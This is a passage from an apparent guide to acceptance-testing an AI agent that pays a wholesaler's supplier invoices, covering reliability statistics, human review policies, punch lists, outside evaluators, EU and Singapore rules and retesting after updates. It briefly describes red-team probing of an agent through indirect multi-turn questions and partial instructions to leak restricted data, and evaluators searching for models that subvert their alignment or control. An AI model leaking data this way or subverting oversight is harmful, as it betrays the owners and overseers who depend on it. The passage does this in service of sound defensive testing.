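Fixing faults during a test brings diminishing returns, because the most frequent faults tend to appear first. Later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves the system less. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system whose developers fixed faults as they appeared. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

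Another idea is to combine several imperfect systems. Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program that vote on each answer. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, at least two will fail in the same run about three times in a trillion. But the versions may share mistakes, and measuring how often they fail together is just as hard as directly measuring how often a very reliable system fails.

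Shared failures are a serious problem for agents that run on the same model, as Anthropic's shopkeeper and its AI chief executive did. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested pairs of agents in which one hands its work to the other, over 18,000 preregistered tasks. When both agents used the same model, both failed in 90.0% of the tasks where at least one did. Using a different model for the second agent significantly weakened the link between their failures. Choosing one from another company made no significant further difference.

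Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surroundings so that the software doesn't have to be extremely reliable. They cite British nuclear guidelines of the time, under which nobody could assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. That is the same figure as the wholesaler's limit on payments to unverified accounts. In their 2011 article, they stress that they never proposed a fixed limit for all software, because what testers can show depends on the system and the evidence. Even so, a claim of such high reliability is much harder to support for a language model than for a short program that shuts down a reactor.

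### Which criteria need enforced limits

| Criterion | What a trial would need | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| At most 2% wrong outcomes | 2,000 checked invoices with at most 29 errors | Trial |
| At most one payment to an unverified account in 10,000 invoices | 30,000 invoices without one | Enforced limit, with separate tests of the agent and the clerks |
| No unapproved payment above $5,000 | No number is enough | Enforced limit, with attempts to get around it |
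| A question whenever order and invoice conflict | 500 to 2,000 conflicts, most of them planted | Software for differences in amounts, and a trial for the rest |

A trial can't show that something never happens, so the $5,000 rule depends on the payment system. Enforcing the limit on accounts makes testing easier, because the wholesaler can then test the agent and the clerks separately. Showing that the agent tries to pay an unverified account on fewer than 1 in 200 invoices takes 598 invoices without an attempt. Showing that clerks wrongly verify fewer than 1 in 50 false accounts takes 149 false requests without a mistake. The two tests need 747 cases in total, instead of 30,000. Each result has its own 5% risk of error, so the combined claim has at least 90% confidence, not 95%.

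The same fraud may fool both the agent and the clerks, so testers should give the clerks requests that have already fooled the agent in simulation. The 1 in 50 then measures how often the clerks fail in the cases that matter, those where the agent has already failed.

### Adding evidence from before the trial

A supplier may object that the wholesaler shouldn't start from ignorance, because laboratory results and other customers' experience are also available. Bayesian methods can include this evidence, but the result depends on how strongly the assessor believes it. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, develop a cautious version. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as the probability that the failure rate lies in a certain range, and the method finds the least favourable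 result consistent with them. Salako and Muhammad calculate the chance that the software will handle a number of future tasks without failing, but the approach also works for a limit on the failure rate.

Suppose the wholesaler is 90% sure before the trial that the agent pays an unverified account at most once in 100,000 invoices. In the worst case consistent with this, there is a 90% chance that the rate is exactly 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is just above 1 in 10,000. After n faultless invoices, the odds that the agent meets the criterion are

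(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.99999 / 0.9999)ⁿ

The odds reach 19 to 1, a probability of 95%, after about 8,300 invoices. If the wholesaler is only 80% sure at the start, it needs about 17,300.

This is far fewer than 30,000, but the reduction depends heavily on the initial belief. Littlewood and Strigini offer a way to judge that belief. If a method has succeeded in all n of its earlier uses, and the assessor had no opinion beforehand, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successful installations, with no failures, would therefore justify an initial belief of 90%. But each of the eight would need to resemble the wholesaler's, and somebody would need to have shown that each achieved 1 in 100,000. A supplier is unlikely to have that evidence. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining evidence helps, but not dramatically.

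### When the numbers are too optimistic

All these calculations assume that the cases are independent. The approval stage covers only 20 regular suppliers, and if the agent can read one invoice from a supplier, it can probably read the next. Statisticians adjust for this with an effective number of cases:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of invoices per supplier, and ρ measures how similar the outcomes for one supplier are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 500 invoices, 25 per supplier and a ρ of only 0.1, the effective number is 147. The wholesaler should therefore count suppliers as well as invoices.

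*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that in the worst case, ignoring even the slightest correlation between failures could lead to dangerously optimistic claims. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that if an assessor allows for correlation and always takes the most pessimistic view, a long enough run without failures reduces confidence. The assessor can explain such a run by supposing that the outcomes are closely linked and the software is not quite good enough. Few owners will want to be that cautious, but the result shows how much the simple formula depends on the assumption that tests are independent.

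A test can also mislead if the agent's error rate changes over the month. Suppose the agent gets 1% of invoices wrong for most of the month and 6% during the month-end rush, when a quarter of the invoices arrive. Its overall error rate is 2.25%, which fails the criterion, but it would pass a test of 2,000 invoices from the quieter weeks 98% of the time. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that nobody knew how to test software in one environment and predict its reliability in another. The wholesaler should draw its cases at random from at least a whole month.

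The person or program that grades the cases makes mistakes too. If graders notice only 60% of the agent's errors, finding none in 149 invoices shows only that the true error rate is below 3.3%, and the wholesaler needs about 250 invoices to show that it is below 2%. Graders can also mark correct invoices as wrong. If they did this to 1% of correct invoices, a perfect agent would fail a test of 500 invoices with four errors allowed 56% of the time.

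To correct for this, Lonkar proposes scoring a separate sample with both the usual grader and a more careful reference procedure. Testers should repeat this for each new version of the agent, because a change in its writing style may affect the grader's scores. For the wholesaler, two experienced clerks could provide the reference scores by examining each case together, using the order, the delivery record and the bank's confirmation.

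### Stopping when the result looks good

If the finance director checks the results after 149, 500 and 2,000 invoices and stops the trial at the first pass, an agent with a true error rate of 2% will pass about 10% of the time, although each test on its own would pass it less than 5% of the time. More checks would raise the risk further, and a dashboard that updates after every invoice makes frequent checking very tempting.

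A sequential test allows the wholesaler to look as often as it likes. The statistician Abraham Wald published the classic version in 1945. It compares how well two error rates explain the results so far, for example an unacceptable 2% and a good 1%. The ratio between them starts at 1 and changes with every invoice:

- A correct invoice multiplies it by 0.99/0.98, or about 1.01.
- An error multiplies it by 0.01/0.02, which halves it.
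- The agent passes if the ratio reaches 20 and fails if it falls to 1/50.

If the agent's true rate is 2% or higher, the ratio has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) gives the general rule that an auditor can keep the risk of a false pass at or below α by passing the agent only once the evidence ratio reaches 1/α. This guarantee holds whatever rule the auditor uses for stopping. Similarly, with the lower limit of 1/50, an agent with a true rate of 1% fails at most 2% of the time.

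An agent that makes no errors passes after 296 invoices, and each error means it must process about 68 more invoices correctly to pass. Testing an agent with a true error rate of 1% takes a little over 900 invoices on average, less than half of the 2,000 that the fixed test needs for similar risks. A bad agent usually fails after about 1,000 invoices.

Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that this kind of test doesn't require independent cases. For the invoice agent, the guarantee against a false pass holds if a bad agent has at least a 2% chance of getting the next invoice wrong, whatever happened on earlier invoices. An agent that makes all its mistakes at month-end doesn't meet this condition, and could pass after 296 invoices in a quiet week. The wholesaler should therefore keep the test running through month-end, even if the agent reaches 20 earlier.

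### How much review an agent needs

The tests so far have treated the agent as if it worked alone. An owner may care more about the errors that remain after people have reviewed some of the work, and about how much review that takes. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for measuring both, called Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment (READY). The owner first sets a target, such as 76% of cases correct, and uses one set of cases to find the cheapest oversight policy that meets it. The owner then freezes the policy and tests it on cases not used to choose it. The policy qualifies only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the share of cases correct is at or above the target.

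For a policy that either accepts a finished result or sends it to a person, the reliability is

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Here c is the share of cases accepted without review, a is the share of those that are correct, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end up correct. Two agents with the same accuracy can need very different amounts of review if one is better at flagging its doubtful answers.

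Chatrath and colleagues tried this with 16 agents on 750 questions about old patient records, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each agent gave a verdict and its confidence as a percentage. The policy accepted verdicts above a confidence threshold and sent the rest to a clinician. They used half of the cases to choose each agent's threshold and the other half to test it.

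On the first half, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. To qualify at the 76% target on the second half, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. The main reason for the difference is that Sonnet 5's confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.68, compared with 0.60 for GPT-5.4).

Fifteen of the 16 agents qualified, though Gemini 3.1 Pro did so only by sending every case to a person. GLM-5.2 failed. Its estimated reliability was 76.2%, but the lower end of the range was 72.5%. To allow for luck in choosing the thresholds, Chatrath and colleagues aimed five percentage points above the target on the first half. Across all the targets they tried, 95% of the policies qualified with this margin and only 46% without it. An owner who picks the policy that just meets the target on past cases should therefore expect it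 to fail to qualify about half the time.

The comparison between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 is less clear-cut than it looks. Agents tend to state their confidence in round percentages, so the threshold for review can move only in jumps, and both policies overshot the target. Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was the better signal, yet Qwen needed review in 61.9% of cases and MiniMax in 33.9%. Under a stricter definition of success that also counted serious faults in how the agent worked, GPT-5.4 needed review in 46.9% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 41.6%, about half the original gap.

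The biggest weakness is that no clinician reviewed the cases for the study. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end up correct. In their results, GPT-5.4's policy qualifies only if that share is at least 80.5%, and Sonnet 5's only if it is at least 67.7%. Their tables imply that both agents were already right in about 55% of the cases they sent for review. If reviewers caught 39% of the wrong ones, as in the programming experiment with hidden faults, and left the right ones alone, about 73% would end up correct, which is enough for Sonnet 5's policy to qualify but not GPT-5.4's.

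Old cases also suit this policy better than most other policies, because the person steps in only after the agent has finished, so a different threshold can't change what the agent did. Policies in which a person steps in earlier need live or simulated runs, which Chatrath and colleagues leave to future work. They work mainly at Scale AI, which sells data and AI services to businesses and could benefit if owners adopted its way of qualifying agents. Several of them also created the set of medical questions. But they publish results that don't favour their method. For example, they had expected a simple rule that sent every "indeterminate" verdict to a person to waste effort, but it needed slightly less review on average than confidence alone.

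The wholesaler could compare a few such rules on its shadow-running records, such as reviewing every invoice from a new supplier or every one where the agent's confidence is low. It would then freeze the best rule and test it on 2,000 new invoices, counting the errors that remain after review. If clerks reviewed only the 40 riskiest payments a day and caught 80% of the errors among them, 0.8% of payments would still be wrong, and the policy would almost certainly pass. If they caught only 39%, 1.4% would be wrong, and the policy would pass only about 60% of the time.

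## Signing off, and testing again after changes

Even if the agent meets the numerical criteria, some faults will still be open and some functions will have had less testing than others, so the wholesaler still has to decide whether to accept it. In a plant, this decision is based on a test report, a punch list of faults and a signed certificate. The report should include failed and abandoned attempts. If the supplier tries four times to pass a test that has a 5% risk of a false pass, the risk of at least one false pass is about 19%, and readers wouldn't see this in a report that covered only the last attempt.

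### Faults that block acceptance

IEC defines a punch list as a list of all problems found, each with the corrective action, the party responsible and the date completed. Users can add columns, and the wholesaler needs one that shows whether a fault blocks acceptance. A fault should block acceptance if it violates a criterion, opens a way around an enforced limit or prevents staff from finding out what the agent did. Other faults can be fixed after acceptance if someone has tried out a workaround and the supplier has a deadline for the fix.

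| Fault | Correction | Responsible | Due | Blocks acceptance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can create a second record for an existing supplier | Remove the permission | Wholesaler's IT staff | April 10 | Yes, because a clerk might verify the wrong account |
| The log lacks 3 of 50 actions | Record every tool call | Supplier | April 17 | Yes, because nobody could trace a wrong payment |
| The payment system misreads dates such as 04/03 | Send the year first | Supplier | April 10 | Yes, because payments go out on the wrong day |
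| The agent asks about differences of a few cents | Revise the instructions | Supplier | May 29 | No, because clerks can dismiss these questions |
| The agent can't open password-protected files | Add a tool for them | Supplier | June 30 | No, because a clerk can process about ten a month |

The wholesaler and the supplier should agree on the rule before the trial, because almost any fault can look minor the week before the planned start.

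Late corrections are riskier for an agent than for a plant. If an electrician moves a cable, the other control loops normally work as before. But if the supplier adds a sentence to the agent's instructions to stop it asking about differences of a few cents, the agent may also stop asking about differences that matter. The supplier should therefore correct all blocking faults before the final month of the trial and leave other corrections until afterwards, when each one counts as a change that needs its own test.

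### Four states of evidence

A single pass or fail for the whole agent would hide large differences between its functions. In Automation World's *Moving Beyond Checklists to Evidence-Based Commissioning of Manufacturing Startups*, the project manager Muhammad Rafay Ikram proposes four states for what a new factory has to be able to do, such as complete a production order:

- Unverified: nobody has demonstrated the function under installed conditions.
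- Demonstrated with constraints: it works, but with a recorded restriction on how people can use it, how well it performs or how easily staff can maintain it.
- Ready for controlled production: tests have proved it for a defined start-up period, with agreed monitoring and responses to problems.
- Ready for sustained production: it meets the criteria for integration, performance and ownership, and no critical restriction remains.

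A function that depends on anything unverified is itself unverified. Ikram dislikes descriptions such as "92 percent ready" because the missing 8 percent may be what the factory needs most.

At the end of the trial, the invoice agent's functions might look like this:

| Function | Evidence | State |
|---|---|---|
| Paying invoices that match their orders | 18 wrong outcomes in 2,000 checked invoices; every attempt to get around the $5,000 limit failed | Ready for sustained production |
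| Writing to suppliers | One good month without prior approval | Ready for controlled production until June 30, with a clerk reading each day's emails |
| Noticing conflicts that software can't detect | 11 of 500 missed, although the test allows only 4 | Demonstrated with constraints: a clerk checks every invoice that comes with a written explanation |
| Handling new bank details | The agent passed every case to a clerk, but nobody has tested the clerks | Unverified |
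| Processing credit notes | None | Unverified |

The decision in the fourth row follows from the rule on dependencies. The agent did its part, but the function also depends on a clerk phoning the right number. Until the clerks have passed their own test, the finance director should confirm every new account personally.

The proposal comes from one engineer, who gives no data on whether factories that use it start up better. The second and third states also overlap, because extra monitoring is a kind of restriction. The wholesaler can avoid confusion by stating what the agent may do in each function, and until when.

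Automation World also recommends recording, for each function, the test conditions, the evidence, the remaining restrictions and the person authorised to accept the result. The start-up package should identify the tested software and configuration and state when to stop. Together with the open punch list, these records would make a good certificate for the agent. The finance director then signs for a particular model version, set of instructions and list of permissions rather than for a product name.

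### Who watches and who signs

The supplier knows the agent best, but it has a financial interest in the agent passing. It should sign a statement that it has delivered the version it tested and disclosed every fault it knows of. The owner signs the acceptance, because it will bear most of the losses. Ideally, the person who signs for the owner is not the person who chose the product, though in a small company they may be the same. The clerks should add their own written comments, including any objections, because they know how many of the agent's mistakes they quietly corrected.

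An independent examiner has less to gain from either result. IMDA describes how Knovel Engineering, a consultancy, tested an internal agent at the Singapore property company City Developments Limited. Knovel used seven accounts and four areas of the business to check whether staff could get information they had no right to see. The testers asked indirect questions over several turns and compared the answers with those that authorised accounts received. They also gave the agent partly correct versions of its instructions to see whether it would fill in the rest. An examiner could check in the same way whether one of the wholesaler's suppliers can get the agent to reveal another's prices.

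An examiner's usefulness depends on what they may see and report. Two AI developers expanded outside examiners' access in late 2026. One of them, Anthropic, announced employee-like access for a team from METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It said that evaluators need expertise and independence, and should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their publications. But Anthropic can require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

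Redactions can remove much of the evidence behind an evaluator's conclusions. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That reason is plausible, but much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways, so readers can't check whether METR chose the right interpretation. METR did have the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

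OpenAI started a pilot of embedded assessments in November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for scope, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models subvert their own alignment or control. Apollo may explain publicly what limited its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access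 that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised.

These assessors examine developers, so their findings may help the wholesaler choose a model but won't reveal a fault in its payment queue. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for their access partly because many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself, and this applies to an accounts office too. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published the paper, but the earlier tests of clerks and approval rules support the point.

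The wholesaler's examiner needs somewhat different rights. The wholesaler needs a complete report that the supplier can't edit, though it needn't be public. If the supplier withholds evidence, the examiner should be free to say so and to explain whether the gap affects the conclusion. The examiner should also hand over the test cases. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, holds that repeatable tests and expertise matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Repeatable tests are particularly useful to an owner, who will need them again after the next update.

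### What official texts require

Singapore's framework for agents is voluntary. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the January announcement by the digital ministry (MDDI), describes it as guidance and says separate guidelines for testing agents were in preparation. The May 2026 version of the framework recommends testing whether an agent completes tasks, follows policies, uses its tools correctly and copes with errors. The test environment should mirror the real one as closely as possible, but IMDA warns against giving an agent access too early to tools that affect the real world. It recommends a gradual rollout with monitoring after testing. The framework covers much of what a site test needs, but it includes no pass marks and no sign-off.

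The 2026 Singapore Consensus sets out research priorities in AI safety and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents includes a principle called validated deployment, under which the criteria for releasing, updating and withdrawing an agent should depend on its autonomy, its capabilities and how sensitive its work is. Deployers decide how much autonomy to allow and when to change it, while outside evaluators test the agent in realistic environments. The Consensus is not binding, and a realistic environment may be a copy of the owner's site rather than the site itself.

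The EU AI Act is binding, but its strictest rules cover only high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that pays suppliers' invoices is not on the Act's list of such systems, though one that also rated the clerks' performance probably would be. Article 60 allows, but does not require, providers of listed systems to test them in real conditions before release. Providers who do so need an approved plan, a registration and usually the participants' informed consent. The test can initially last up to six months. These rules have applied since August 2, 2026.

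Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions, appoint competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months and inform affected workers. These duties were also due to start in August 2026, but the EU's legislators agreed that year to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Once the duties apply, an organisation could comply without testing the system on its own site.

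Article 50 does apply to an invoice agent in the EU. Since August 2026, it has required providers to design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. For most other things, including a site test, the wholesaler has to rely on its contract.

### Why acceptance expires

Acceptance covers the agent and the workplace as they were during the tests. Changes after commissioning were the second most common primary cause in HSE's study of control-system incidents. An agent has more parts that can change unnoticed than a control system does.

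IMDA recommends defining in advance what triggers a review. Its examples include model updates and modified tools, a changed business context, worse performance and new regulations. For the wholesaler, the triggers and tests could be these:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version | Replay of old invoices, manipulation tests, two weeks of shadow running, then the approval stage |
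| Changed instructions | Paired replay of 500 invoices, plus every case saved from an earlier fault |
| New scaffold version | Loop checks, lost replies, stop and restart, then a paired replay |
| New tool or permission | Attempts at forbidden acts, a loop check, attacks through any new channel, limited authority for the new function |
| More notes in memory | A person reads the notes; paired replay with and without them |
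| Update to the order or payment system | Loop checks, and one dummy invoice from mailbox to payment |
| New kind of work, such as German invoices | Revision of the specification, then shadow running on those invoices |
| New clerks, or fewer of them | Planted errors, alerts, and the phone check for new bank details |
| No known change | Weekly sample of decisions, and a full replay once a year |

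In a paired replay, the old and new versions process the same invoices, and a clerk examines only the cases where they differ. If the new version introduces errors on 1% of invoices, the probability that at least one appears among 500 is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

The agent's results also vary from run to run, so the tester should run the old version twice to see how many differences arise by chance. Three runs of 500 invoices cost at most $750 in computing.

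IMDA suggests that minor changes, such as refinements to a prompt, may get a lighter review than a new model. This is reasonable for paperwork and approvals, but it makes sense to run the paired replay even for small edits, because a single sentence about partial deliveries could change hundreds of payments.

Some changes happen gradually or without notice. A supplier may redesign its invoices, the warehouse may get busier, or the agent may accumulate notes that slowly alter how it treats certain suppliers. The weekly sample may show that something has changed before anyone knows what. In that case, the affected function should go back to an earlier state, such as "demonstrated with constraints", while staff look for the cause.

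### Updates that the agent writes itself

An agent may also propose changes to its own instructions, tools or memory. Suppose clerks have repeatedly told the invoice agent not to question small freight charges, and it drafts a rule to accept charges of up to $50 even if the order doesn't mention freight. A fraudulent supplier could exploit this rule by adding $49 to every invoice.

Lonkar's method for such cases, published in November 2026, keeps a proposed update out of use until it has passed an audit and a limited trial. For the freight rule, it would work like this:

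1. The owner freezes the proposed rule, and the agent continues under the old instructions.
2. Testers run both versions on fresh invoices that played no part in producing the rule.
3. The new version must be clearly better on at least one main measure, such as needless questions, and no more than slightly worse on any protected one, such as catching overcharges.
4. It must also pass every mandatory check, for example that it adds no permissions.
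5. The new version handles a small share of live invoices and can't change itself further during this time.
6. The owner adopts the rule if the trial meets criteria set in advance, and otherwise restores the old version.

If Δ is the new version's score minus the score of the version it is compared with, step 3 requires

Δ ≥ δ for at least one main measure, and Δ ≥ −ε for every protected measure

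where δ is the smallest worthwhile gain and ε the largest acceptable loss. Testers apply these limits to cautious lower estimates of Δ, so a lucky sample is unlikely to be enough. If the evidence is inconclusive, the old version stays.

Testers measure an update's gain against the current version, but its loss against a fixed reference version. Otherwise, eight updates that each lose half a percentage point could all pass, although together they lose four points. If the owner later replaces the reference version, testers compare the new one with the old in a separate test, and the loss allowed in that test counts towards the total.

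Lonkar tested the statistics on simulated data. In one setting, the everyday grader overrated every update by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, so updates that lowered the true score by 0.10 appeared to raise it by 0.15. A procedure that relied on this grader accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated campaigns. Lonkar's procedure, which checks the grader against a more reliable one, accepted none. This is to be expected, because the simulation included exactly the fault that the method corrects. With no bias, or a bias of 0.10, neither procedure accepted a harmful update.

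The method also needs a lot of data. With 5,000 audit cases and another 5,000 for checking the grader, for each update and measure, it accepted only 53 to 76% of the good updates. With 20,000 cases of each kind, it accepted all of them. Each of these updates raised the true score by 0.25. Most of the wholesaler's improvements will be far smaller, and it receives only 4,000 invoices a month. The wholesaler would do better to switch off self-modification and let the agent suggest rules to a clerk. If the clerk likes one, the wholesaler can test it as an ordinary change to the instructions.

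### When the supplier can change the model remotely

The wholesaler can't repeat a test after a change it doesn't know about. IMDA advises owners to clarify each party's obligations in the contract and to consider terms on security, performance guarantees and data protection. It doesn't mention notice of model changes in its short passage on contracts, so the wholesaler should add a term requiring that notice.

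The wholesaler could ask for 30 days' notice of any change to the model, scaffold or standing instructions, with access to the new version in a test environment during that period. That would leave time for a replay and two weeks of shadow running. Somebody at the wholesaler also has to act on the notice. According to IMDA, the internal team at PwC Singapore that built a report-drafting agent also monitors for model changes and manages updates, so the agent's users don't have to.

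The contract should also name a fixed version of the model. An agreement to provide "the latest model" lets the supplier replace the accepted agent without breaking the contract. The clause should also cover the filters, the tool descriptions and the way the scaffold shortens long emails, because the supplier may change these even if the model stays the same. It should state how long the version will remain available, since developers retire old models and the supplier may have no say in that.

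The supplier could keep the previous version running for 90 days after each change so that the wholesaler can switch back to it. The wholesaler should test switching back before it needs to. Lonkar notes that restoring an older version may also require restoring its memory or converting stored data, because the new version may have saved information in a form the old one can't use.

Urgent security repairs are a reasonable exception to the notice period, since waiting 30 days could leave the agent open to attack. The supplier could install such a repair immediately and tell the wholesaler the same day. A clerk would then have to approve every payment until the replay and the manipulation tests are complete.

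A large supplier may refuse some of these terms to a small customer. The wholesaler can still watch for unannounced changes by running the same 100 stored invoices every Monday, for at most $50 a week. If two decisions normally differ from the accepted results, eight or more would differ by chance in only about one week in 1,000. Such a result would be a good reason to return the agent to the approval stage and phone the supplier. A small change could still go unnoticed, so the wholesaler should keep the agent's payment limit low if the supplier offers neither notice nor a fixed version.
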